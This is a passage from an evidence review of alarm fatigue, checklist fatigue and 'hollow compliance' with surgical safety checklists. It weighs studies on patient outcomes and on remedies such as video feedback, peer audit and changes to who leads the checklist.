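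More recent work shows a similar mixture. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. For every 60 extra alarms an hour, the median rose by about half a second for the most severe alarms and about 12 seconds for less severe ones. The researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones. Alarms were also more frequent when the department was crowded, so workload may again explain some of the delay.

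A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled the alarms or avoided using them because earlier experience had been so exhausting. Studies of response times miss the most extreme reaction, because nobody can respond to a disabled alarm.

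### Why responses fall

Nurses may learn that an alarm has little value. One Swedish nurse told Johansson and colleagues about "the boy who cried wolf". In laboratory experiments cited by Bonafide and colleagues, people exposed to many false alarms soon learned to ignore them or respond more slowly. Trust seems to matter too. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024), nurses who had lost trust in alarms after false ones reported more alarm fatigue. But the survey relied on nurses' own reports of both lost trust and fatigue, and its statistical model explained only about a fifth of the variation.

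A related idea is probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. If staff responded to a random 9% of the alarms in the worked example, they would reach only about eight of the 95 patients in danger. The Philadelphia nurses did far better because they did not choose at random.

Habituation is a different process, in which people respond less to something simply because it is repeated, as when they stop noticing a ticking clock. It can happen even if every alarm is true. With habituation, a new alert should work best in its first weeks and then become less effective. A third possibility is overload, in which staff receive too much information at once to sort the useful from the useless.

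Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared habituation and overload as explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and included 1.27 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of them. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

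The researchers found no sign of habituation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one got a good response at first and a weaker one later. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a very small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

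The 30% figure is large enough to cancel out the benefit of an extra reminder. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With four reminders and an acceptance rate of 14%, the clinician acts on 0.56. Limited time could also explain this pattern without any fatigue. A doctor who has time for about one extra task every two visits would produce nearly the same numbers while reading every reminder carefully. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the number of patients or visits per year, but they did not measure time pressure during a visit.

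Dismissals of repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted the first one. Some of those clinicians had presumably stopped reading the reminders, but others may have remembered that the patient had refused the vaccine.

A fourth explanation comes from research on visual search, such as looking for a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a suitcase. People miss a target more often when it is rare, partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and stop searching sooner. This can happen even when they are trying hard and have heard no false alarms.

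*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (2020) illustrates how people can overlook something they would easily recognise. Volunteers searched displays for specific objects and also for anything in a broad category, such as fruit or furniture. In most experiments they missed 30% or more of the category targets, but they classified an item correctly 98% of the time when the researchers directed their attention to it. The trolley case may have been similar, since the nurse would probably have identified a pacing lead correctly if someone had held it up and asked what it was.

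### From alarms to checklists

Writers on checklist fatigue often treat alarm fatigue as a close relative. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Clinicians pay less attention to alarms when they hear many that need no action.
2. They do so because the alarms recur and rarely reveal a problem.
3. Safety checks also recur and rarely reveal a problem.
4. Clinicians will therefore pay less attention to checks as they do more of them.

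The claim about alarms is well supported in the laboratory but less so in hospitals, where the larger Philadelphia study did not reproduce the smaller one's result. The claim that checks rarely find anything is surely true. In that study, one in 235 alarms was actionable, whereas in the previous section's made-up example, comparing consent forms with scans reveals a mismatch once in 10,000 operations. If attention depended only on how often an alarm or check revealed a real problem, attention to checks should be far worse than attention to alarms.

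The argument is weakest where it extends from alarms to other recurring tasks that seldom find a problem. An alarm interrupts the nurse without any effort on her part and often keeps sounding until she does something. Staff have to start a checklist themselves, and they can tick "leads present" without opening the drawer. Checks should be more vulnerable to inattention than alarms in one respect, because someone who ignores an alarm usually knows it, while someone who glances at a familiar trolley may sincerely believe that the leads were there.

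In another respect they should be less vulnerable. People learn to distrust false alarms because they give wrong information, but a trolley check that finds everything in place is correct, though it may be boring. Research on rare targets is therefore a better comparison than the boy who cried wolf, because those searchers also conclude correctly, many times in a row, that nothing is there.

However, that research applies better to procedural checks than to communication prompts. Asking the surgeon about expected blood loss can be useful even when there is no error to find. If staff stop listening to the answer, repetition may be the reason, but we can't establish that from experiments on spotting fruit.

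Operating-room teams check the patient's identity in every operation, often twice, and almost never find the wrong patient. Yet in most hospitals they skip this check less often than almost any other, which also counts against the simple argument that repetition and the rarity of errors are enough to make staff neglect a check. Staff seem to protect the checks they consider vital, much as the Philadelphia nurses hurried to respond to the lethal rhythms. Fatigue could still lead them to skip items they consider less important, or to recite the patient's name without looking at the wristband.

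### Direct evidence on checklists

The largest body of direct evidence consists of opinions. Pereira, da Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Safe surgery checklist*, reviewed 43 studies of what helps and hinders the surgical checklist. Pooling the results, they estimated that 22% of professionals considered it a waste of time, 14% found it redundant, and 44% reported resistance to it or disbelief in its benefits. The results varied substantially between studies, so these percentages are a poor guide to any one hospital.

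The figures are also weak evidence about fatigue, because a surgeon can call the checklist a waste of time before ever using it, and a nurse who values it highly can still lose focus. If anything, they favour disbelief as an explanation, since respondents cited it about twice as often as wasted time and three times as often as redundancy. But a questionnaire is unlikely to detect lapses of attention that people do not notice in themselves.

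Experts have warned about checklist fatigue for years. In *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (2023), Conroy, Faught and colleagues warn American radiotherapy departments that using too many checklists can make them less reliable, and advise reserving them for critical steps that people often miss. In *Paradigm shifts in critical care medicine* (2015), Vincent and Creteur warn that people may tick through a long list without reading it, especially when short of time. Both warnings are sensible, but neither is supported by measurements of how attention changes as checklists get longer or more numerous.

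Most experiments that measure the quality of checking compare having a checklist with not having one, and checking tends to be better with one. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight medical physicists reviewed radiotherapy plans containing planted errors. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one. All used the checklist in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Among trainees, the group with the checklist found 70% of the errors and the group without it found 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

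In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, researchers tracked people's eyes as they rechecked their own readings of heart tracings. With a checklist, they looked for longer and at more of the tracing, and corrected 0.27 errors per tracing, compared with 0.04 when they had only a general prompt to think analytically. They had made about 1.5 errors per tracing, so most errors remained even after they used the checklist.

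A checklist can therefore direct attention, at least when it is new and errors are common. In the radiotherapy study, each physicist had five errors to find in every ten plans. Fatigue should appear when people have done a check hundreds of times and gone months without finding an error, but this study, like other short experiments, didn't test those conditions.

Checklists in ordinary use vary enough in length to compare long ones with short ones. *Optimizing ward rounds* (2025) covers 51 studies of ward-round checklists and standard forms, which had between six and 29 items, with a median of 13. But the studies measured outcomes such as round length, readmissions and infections, which can't show whether staff checked the 29th item as carefully as the sixth. A simple comparison by length would also be misleading if hospitals wrote longer lists for sicker patients.

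None of these studies varied the number of checks staff had to do and measured how well they did them. Checklist fatigue is a plausible explanation for hollow compliance, but nobody has shown that it is a cause.

Hospitals could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by randomly giving half of their resuscitation trolleys a short daily checklist and the other half a long one, with the same essential items on both. Someone would occasionally replace an essential item with a clearly labelled dummy, keep the real one within reach for emergencies, and see whether staff noticed at the next check. The swaps would have to be rare, or staff would start looking for them. With 100 trolleys and one swap in every 200 checks, each group would have about 50 swaps after 200 days, enough to reveal a large difference in how often staff noticed them.

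## Whether skipped checklist items harm patients

Skipping a checklist item can harm patients only if using the checklist prevents harm, and the two best-known studies disagree on whether it does.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of WHO's pilot at eight hospitals, four in rich countries (London, Seattle, Toronto and Auckland) and four in poorer ones (Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania). The researchers collected data on 3,733 patients, told each hospital's project leader where care was falling short, introduced the checklist, and then collected data on another 3,955 patients. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

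In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked each hospital when it had started using a checklist, then used administrative health data to compare three months of surgery before that date with three months after it. The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After adjustment for the mix of patients and operations, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Complications did not fall among children in Ontario either. They followed 4.08% of operations in a year before the province required checklists and 4.12% in a year after public reporting began.

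In the Ontario study, the odds of death fell by an estimated 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the result does not show that the checklist had no effect. If the 0.06 percentage point drop in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the second period alone. But the interval rules out a reduction close to the pilot's near-halving of deaths.

### A randomised trial and an international cohort

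Both studies compared hospitals with their own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. A Norwegian trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, dealt with this better. It introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time, in an order decided by drawing numbers. In this stepped-wedge design, some specialties are still working without the checklist while others already have it, which helps to separate its effect from a general improvement.

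Complications in the trial fell from 19.9% to 12.4%, counting the 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist. The trial's headline figure of 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts. The 12.4% figure gives the fairer comparison, because each specialty got the checklist at a randomly assigned time, but the teams chose when to skip it.

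The two percentages imply that about 15% of patients in those 820 operations had complications, still well below the 19.9% before the checklist. Partial use may have helped, or something other than the checklist may have improved. The trial randomised only five groups, and surgeons and ward doctors coded the complications themselves. Orthopaedic operations were also more common in the later period, although the effect remained after adjustment for specialty, urgency and patients' health. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, almost entirely at the smaller hospital, but the fall was not statistically significant.

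*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2018) used data from the International Surgical Outcomes Study (ISOS), which covered a week of planned inpatient surgery in each of 27 countries. Teams used a checklist for about 90% of the 44,814 patients. These patients' adjusted odds of dying were about half those of the other patients (odds ratio 0.49), but their odds of a complication were about the same (1.02).

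Abbott and colleagues found that patients treated with a surgical checklist had a lower death rate but not fewer complications. This is odd, because a checklist should save lives mainly by preventing complications. Hospitals that use it may be better at treating complications on the ward. The lower death rate may also partly reflect which countries use checklists most. The researchers' model for complications allowed for differences between countries, but they could not get the equivalent model for deaths to work. They warn that the result could reflect better care generally.

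| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, all operations | Randomised order, 5 specialties | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% → 12.4% |
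| Abbott and colleagues, unadjusted | Without and with a checklist, 497 hospitals | 1.0% and 0.4% | 16.9% and 16.7% (not significant) |

Abbott and colleagues also pooled 11 studies, including the pilot study, the Ontario study and their own. Patients treated with a checklist had 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications. But nearly 90% of the variation between the studies was due to something other than chance, so these averages may not apply to any particular hospital.

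### Did Ontario have the checklist only on paper?

One way to reconcile the pilot with Ontario is to blame hollow compliance:

1. The checklist prevents deaths and complications when teams perform it.
2. Ontario's compliance figures show that staff recorded the checklist, not that teams performed it.
3. Ontario's teams performed much less of it than they recorded.
4. The lack of a clear benefit in Ontario is therefore due to poor performance, not to a fault in the checklist.

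Lucian Leape doubted the compliance figures in an editorial published with the Ontario study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues also thought inadequate adherence might explain their result. Later that year they subtitled another article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?". In a reply published by Longwoods, leaders of the pilot's Toronto site objected to the study's methods and conclusions and feared that the study would do patients a disservice.

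The claim about the compliance figures is the strongest part of the argument. Hospitals supplied the figures themselves, and the provincial rate never fell below 98% after June 2010. The comparison of outcomes used the date each hospital said it had adopted a checklist, not these percentages, and that date gives no information about what teams did afterwards.

Whether performance was low is less certain, because nobody systematically watched Ontario's operating rooms during the study. The interviews and observations from Canadian hospitals described earlier make low performance likely, as do the video studies from elsewhere. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some kind of education or special programme when they introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues also found that hospitals that adopted it early, presumably with more enthusiasm, had no better results than those that waited.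 This is only weak evidence against the hollow-compliance explanation, since an early start doesn't guarantee careful use.

We can roughly estimate how poorly Ontario's teams would have had to perform the checklist by assuming that its benefit is proportional to how well teams perform it. The fairest comparison is with the pilot's four hospitals in rich countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6% and complications from 10.3% to 7.1%.

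| Outcome | Fall at the pilot's rich-country hospitals | Best estimate for Ontario | Largest fall within Ontario's 95% interval | Largest share of the pilot's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 33% | 9% | 20% | 60% |
| Complications | 31% | 3% | 10% | 32% |

On these assumptions, poor use of the checklist would explain the result for complications only if Ontario's teams performed it at most about a third as well as the pilot's teams. Performance that poor is possible, since teams in the large North American video study completed only about a quarter of the time-out prompts. The limit for deaths is much looser, and it is also less reliable because the fall in deaths at the four pilot hospitals was not statistically significant. Administrative data may also have missed complications in Ontario, which would make any improvement harder to detect.

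So hollow compliance could explain Ontario's result, but this is unproven because the explanation also assumes that the pilot measured the checklist's true effect.

### Safe hospitals, general improvement or a small effect

Ontario's patients may have had little to gain from the checklist, since about 60% of the procedures were day surgery and a fifth were eye operations. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies and found that deaths fell significantly in 75% of the studies from developing countries but in none from developed countries.

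Poorer hospitals might benefit more because hospitals that already give antibiotics on time have less room to improve. At one poorer hospital in the pilot, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

But safe hospitals can't be the whole explanation, because complications fell in Norway, which is also a rich country. Ontario also had many high-risk patients. Deaths among emergency cases fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a relative drop of about 9%, which was similar to the drop for other patients and again not significant. If routine eye operations had masked a large benefit, it should have appeared among the emergency cases.

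Before-and-after studies also count improvements that would have happened anyway as effects of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues argued that the pilot, which lasted less than a year, was too short for a general trend to produce such a large change. That is reasonable, but along with the checklist, hospitals got feedback on their weaknesses, visits from the lead researchers and a full-time data collector. People may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied, although the results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the operating room.

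In the pilot, Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as timely antibiotics and sponge counts. At one of the eight hospitals, teams carried out all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, one of only three significant falls among the hospitals. The fall may have come from introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or it may have had little to do with the checklist.

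More recent studies still have this problem. *Prevalence of adverse events in hip and knee arthroplasties* reports fewer adverse events after two surgical checklists were introduced, and *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths declined over time. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* offers a better comparison, reporting that deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery. A general improvement in hospital care is therefore a less likely explanation, but surgery could have improved for reasons other than the checklist.

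Urbach and colleagues point out that a background trend toward safer surgery can't explain why Ontario saw so little change. Such a trend should have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

The remaining possibility is that the checklist has a real but small effect. Detecting a 10% fall from a death rate of 0.71% would take about 208,000 procedures in each period (for an 80% chance of a significant result), roughly twice as many as Ontario had. A single hospital would have too few procedures to reliably detect an effect that small, and any significant falls that single hospitals reported would mostly be due to chance or to other changes. Hospitals are also more likely to publish good results. A small effect would therefore produce much the same mixed results that de Jager and colleagues found, with complications falling significantly in ten of 20 studies and rising in one.

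The Norwegian trial is the best reason to expect more than a small effect, at least on complications. Poor performance of the checklist probably explains part of Ontario's result, but a small effect fits the Ontario figures about as well, and both could be true. A report by Lifebox and Ariadne Labs, two organisations that work on safer surgery, credits the checklist with large reductions in harm "when implemented effectively". That may well be right, but if advocates' only evidence of ineffective use is that patients did no better, no result could count against the checklist. Testing the hollow-compliance explanation requires measuring how well staff perform the checklist separately from how patients fare.

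### Linking the quality of a check to what happened to the patient

*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* reviews 300 studies covering more than seven million operations. Most of the studies did not describe how teams completed the checklist. In those that did, the checklist was more clearly associated with better communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than with fewer complications and deaths. Most research on whether the checklist works therefore doesn't separate checklists that teams performed from those that a nurse filled in.

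Researchers can make that distinction with video. *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,581 patients at one referral centre that had the OR Black Box in its operating rooms. Patients whose teams scored better on the checklist were less likely to die and left hospital sooner. Better time-outs and better debriefings were each associated with fewer deaths, and better debriefings were also associated with shorter stays and fewer admissions to intensive care.

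The result for debriefings is somewhat suspect, because a debriefing takes place when the operation is nearly over, and a team rushing an unstable patient to intensive care is unlikely to stop for one. In that case the patient's condition causes the poor debriefing, not the other way round. A debriefing can still help the patient's recovery, for example by making sure that the next team knows about heavy bleeding.

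A smaller study comes closer to separating real checks from nominal ones. According to Periop Leader, the researchers scored the pre-incision checklist for adherence (whether the team did the items) and fidelity (whether it did them purposefully). Of the 591 operations studied, 110 had at least one recorded delay, mostly because equipment was missing or not working.

| Score | Operations with a delay | Operations without a delay |
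|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Fidelity | 77.1% | 80.5% |

Only fidelity differed between the two groups. We would expect this from hollow compliance, since saying "equipment, yes" without looking doesn't reveal a missing clamp. But the difference is just 3.4 percentage points, and a delay doesn't necessarily injure the patient. A team that discovers the missing clamp halfway through an operation may lose only ten minutes.

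In both studies, the teams that ran checklists well may have had better results for other reasons. A surgeon who listens to the nurses at the time-out probably listens to them during the operation too. The type of patient also affects the comparison, because teams skip more checks in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die.

Differences between patients could link incomplete checklists to higher death rates even if the checklist had no effect. Suppose a hospital operates on 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 are emergencies with a 10% risk of death and the rest are planned cases with a 0.5% risk. If teams complete the checklist in 90% of planned operations and 30% of emergencies, about 0.8% of patients with a completed checklist would die, compared with 4.7% of those without one.

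| | Planned operations | Emergencies | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 16,200 | 600 | 141 | 0.8% |
| Checklist not completed | 1,800 | 1,400 | 149 | 4.7% |
| All patients | 18,000 | 2,000 | 290 | 1.5% |

Patients with a completed checklist seem to have less than a fifth of the risk of dying of patients whose checklist was not completed, although the checklist had no effect. Their death rate is also well below the hospital's overall rate, so comparing them with patients treated before the checklist was introduced would make the checklist look highly effective.

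Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that completed the checklist in full for only 39% of operations after making it mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds ratio for death was 0.23 for patients with a full checklist, 1.16 for those with a partial one and 1.57 for those with none. If the checklist merely helped the patients who got it, those without one should have had about the same risk as before, but their risk was higher. Urbach and colleagues think selection probably explains much of the difference.

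Researchers can adjust for emergencies, but not easily for a team's habits. They can also examine the steps between the checklist and the outcome. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues did this in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization’s Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, using 3,702 operations from the larger hospital in the Norwegian trial. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the share of patients who got antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and use of warm-air blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

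Those changes are in the right direction, but they seem too small to explain the result. In the researchers' model, antibiotics before the incision were associated with 46% lower odds of infection, and warm-air blankets with 76% lower odds. Even if both measures caused all of those differences, their wider use would have cut infections by only about 12%, or about 20% in operations where the team used the whole checklist. Infections fell by about half. Better communication prompted by the checklist may explain the rest, or the hospital may have improved in ways unrelated to the checklist.

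The Norwegian measure of full use also has a weakness, because it came mainly from what nurses entered in the electronic record, although project team members were in the operating rooms to advise and observe. The trial is therefore good evidence for introducing the checklist with plenty of support, but weaker evidence about what happens when a team skips a particular item.

### When a false tick is worse than no tick

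In the harm discussed so far, a skipped check leaves the patient no safer than if the checklist did not exist. A false tick could leave the patient worse off than that, if a colleague takes it to mean that someone has already done the check and so doesn't do it. This is false assurance, and it happens only when somebody sees or hears about the tick and acts differently because of it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients reach the operating room without an antibiotic they need. With no checklist, the anaesthetist notices 70% of these omissions. When the box is already ticked, the anaesthetist relaxes and notices only 40%. A real check corrects 90% of omissions before the box is ticked.

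| | Omissions left for the anaesthetist to notice | Share noticed | Patients without the antibiotic at incision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| Ticked after a real check | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Ticked without a check | 50 | 40% | 30 |

In this example, 15 patients go without if there is no checklist, and 30 do if every tick is false. If a fraction *h* of the ticks are false, the number is 3 + 27*h*, which reaches 15 when *h* is about 44%. A hospital with a higher share of false ticks would do better to have no checklist. The harm depends on how much people rely on the record. If ticks had no effect on the anaesthetist, even an entirely false checklist would waste time but leave patients no worse off than having none.

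There is little direct evidence on that. Some cases described earlier fit the idea, such as the surgeon who removed the wrong piece of skin after someone recorded the site as marked. But a case report can't show whether she would have checked more carefully if the box had been blank.

The Norwegian data are more systematic, but only suggestive. In 256 operations after the checklist was introduced, teams used no part of it, and some aspects of care were worse than before its introduction. Only 54.7% of patients had their surgical site marked, compared with 69.4% before, and 33.2% got their antibiotics after the incision instead of before it, compared with 12.5%. Staff may have come to rely on the checklist to remind them, and then forgotten these steps when nobody ran it.

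That would be a drawback of relying on checklists, but not quite false assurance, because these operations were recorded as having no checklist. The patients probably differed from the earlier ones, too. A larger share of them got antibiotics at some point (79%, compared with 67% before), which suggests a different mix of operations. If the worse care had harmed them, one would expect more infections, but they did not have more. The Dutch patients with no checklist had a higher risk of death than patients in the earlier period, but emergencies could account for that.

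Ontario also had some unexplained increases in complications. After hospitals introduced the checklist, deep vein blood clots rose from 0.03% to 0.07% of procedures, and the odds of a complication after day surgery became about two and a half times as high. False assurance could in principle explain these increases, but so could changes in how hospitals diagnosed or coded complications. Urbach and colleagues tested many outcomes and subgroups, and found some improvements, such as fewer unplanned returns to the operating room. The data don't show whether the patients who were harmed had false ticks in their records.

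Researchers could detect false assurance only by comparing operations in which staff falsely recorded a check as done with otherwise similar operations in which they openly recorded it as not done. Video could identify both kinds. Deaths are too rare to be a useful outcome, so it would be better to measure whether a colleague repeats the check or notices the omission.

A simulation could test this without risk to patients. Each surgical team would prepare for the same mock operation with the antibiotic missing. Half the teams would find the antibiotic box already ticked and half would find it blank, and the researchers would count how many noticed the problem before the incision. If the true rates were 40% with a ticked box and 70% with a blank one, as in the example, about 42 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group with no checklist would show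 whether a false tick is worse than having no list, or only worse than a blank box.

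## What has closed the gap between record and practice

A hospital can narrow the gap between its records and its practice by getting staff to do more of the checks they record, or to stop recording checks they haven't done. Most improvement projects aim to increase the number of checks done. But many hospitals judge the result from the forms, and a campaign that only produces fuller forms widens the gap. If teams do 50% of the items and tick 90%, persuading nurses to tick the rest raises recorded compliance to 100% and widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 50. Evaluators therefore need to observe operations, as well as read the forms, to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

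### Cameras with immediate feedback

The strongest test of a remedy took place at Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York. The hospital's auditors had visited operating rooms at random and found near-perfect compliance, yet serious preventable errors kept happening. In 2013, the hospital began sending video from 23 operating rooms to Arrowsight, a company that also reviewed video for fast-food and meatpacking businesses.

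The video was blurred and had no sound. A pause passed if the surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist used a yellow-backed checklist, paid attention, held the pause at the right point in the operation and spent at least 60 seconds on the time-out or 30 seconds on any other pause.

For two months, Arrowsight's auditors measured compliance without giving feedback. The hospital then retrained all its staff and randomly assigned rooms to receive feedback or not for the next three months. Results from the feedback rooms appeared on hallway screens within about three minutes, and staff got text messages such as "time out failed". A support team also contacted any room that failed a check so that the staff there could repeat it properly. In the last two months, every room got feedback.

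| Pause | Passed at baseline | Passed without feedback | Passed with feedback | Passed once all rooms had feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 25% | 40% | 64% | 91% |
| Time-out | 16% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 32% | 51% | 66% | 84% |

(The trial's abstract gives 77% for time-outs without feedback, but the reported odds ratio of 3.37 fits the 63% in the results much better.)

Time-outs improved by 47 percentage points even in rooms without feedback. The retraining may explain that, and staff who worked in rooms with and without feedback may have carried good habits between them. Feedback added another 21 points at the time-out and 24 at the sign-in. Because rooms were randomly assigned to receive feedback, the extra improvement is good evidence that it changed what teams did.

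Teams held the pauses better, but they did not necessarily check more. Without sound, the auditors could not tell whether anyone had mentioned the antibiotic, and a team that stood attentively around a yellow sheet for a minute would have passed. Even that would be progress in many hospitals, since the typical Copenhagen time-out lasted less than a minute. Arrowsight also paid for the trial, although its auditors did not know which rooms were getting feedback.

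### Colleagues as observers

Hospitals can also have their own staff observe checklist use and give colleagues feedback. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022), 74 staff from Swiss hospitals took a one-day course and then watched their colleagues use the checklist. Eleven hospitals supplied 715 usable observations. Observers gave feedback after 79% of them, usually in less than a minute.

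Unlike the New York auditors, these observers were close enough to see whether anyone checked an item against the evidence. On average, the coordinator read out 86% of the standard items and somebody else confirmed 76%, but staff checked only 41% against another source, such as the wristband. At the time-out, the coordinator read out the patient's identity in 97% of cases, so an auditor listening to a recording would have counted nearly all of those identity checks as done, but somebody checked the identity against another source in 45%.

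Fridrich and colleagues tested whether peer feedback was practical, not whether it improved anything. Most teams took it well, with 64% reacting positively and 1% negatively. But colleagues may be lenient judges. They recorded teams using the checklist 98% of the time, which the researchers suspect is too high. Observers also get tired, and a trial run suggested that nobody should do more than five observations in a row.

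Brown and colleagues measured change at the Adelaide hospital where observers had found 3.5% compliance despite a perfect record. The hospital replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and publicity campaign, coached staff and adjusted the process in response to their comments. Over five rounds of direct observation, compliance rose to 63%. Practice improved, but the study had no comparison group, and nobody can tell which of the measures worked.

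More than a third of the checks still fell short at the end. *SSCL adherence* (2022), a reader's response in the same journal, suggests one possible reason, that the list was still too long. The hospital said it had cut the list from 21 items to 19, but the reader counted 26 separate questions.

### Who leads and where the list hangs

An Auckland hospital that had taken part in WHO's pilot changed who ran the checklist. The circulating nurse used to lead all three pauses from a sheet of paper while anaesthetists kept inserting drips and surgeons arranging drapes. Nurses often recited the list from memory, so they left items out and occasionally invented new ones. Two rounds of observation, in 2011 and 2013, found little general improvement despite reminders in between.

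In October 2014, the hospital hung large posters of the checklist on the operating room walls and divided the leadership, with anaesthetists now leading the sign-in, surgeons the time-out and nurses the sign-out. The reasoning was that a surgeon who has to read out the list can't arrange drapes at the same time. In January 2015, an observer watched 261 pauses in 111 operations without telling staff why.

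| Measure | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-outs held | 22% | 84% |
| Sign-in items spoken | 60% | 92% |
| Time-out items spoken | 84% | 93% |
| Sign-out items spoken | 80% | 99% |
| Time-outs with at least one attentive person from each profession | 15% | 92% |
| Sign-outs with at least one attentive person from each profession | 9% | 25% |

Nurses led the sign-out both before and after the change. They told the researchers that calling for it had felt like imposing on colleagues until surgeons and anaesthetists began leading pauses of their own. But the surgeons usually kept stitching during the sign-out, much as they had during the time-out when nurses led it. Leading a pause seems to ensure that the leader pays attention, but not that others do.

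This was a before-and-after study with a single observer, and it ended about three months after the change. But earlier reminders had failed, which makes it less likely that practice was improving anyway. In *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, a study of five Chinese hospitals, Tan, Ngwayi and colleagues (2021) also found signs that it matters who leads the time-out. Teams discussed expected blood loss at 8% and 24% of time-outs in the two hospitals where nurses led, compared with 65% to 100% in the three where anaesthetists usually did. The hospitals differed in other ways, but nurses may well find it harder than anaesthetists to question a surgeon.

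### Whether the patient got the antibiotic

Most of these projects measured what staff said. *Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021), a study at Gloucestershire Royal Hospital in England, also recorded whether staff had carried out each action before the first incision. Teams discussed antibiotics at 99% of time-outs but gave them before the incision only 62% of the time. They discussed warming the patient at every time-out but had started it in only 48% of cases.

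The time-out took place soon after the patient entered the room, when staff were still busy with other things. The checklist item "Antibiotics?" therefore served as a reminder to give them later, which staff sometimes forgot to do. The hospital moved the time-out to just before the incision, shortened the list and put it on the wall. It also reworded some items, changing "VTE prophylaxis" (measures against blood clots) to "VTE prophylaxis on".

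| Measure | April–May 2018 (97 time-outs) | September 2018 (18) | December 2018 (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out items discussed | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Staff paying attention | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Antibiotics given before incision | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Warming started before incision | 48% | 75% | 100% |

In September, everyone was paying attention and teams discussed nearly every item, but the figure for antibiotics had hardly changed, which shows that teams can score well on discussion and attention and still miss a dose.

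The perfect scores in December are less certain than they look. They come from orthopaedic operations only, whereas the first audit covered several specialties, so some of the difference may reflect the type of surgery. Even if all 23 patients needed antibiotics, a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of about 85%. Cushley and colleagues also note that staff knew the audits were going on.

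### A listener who knows the answers

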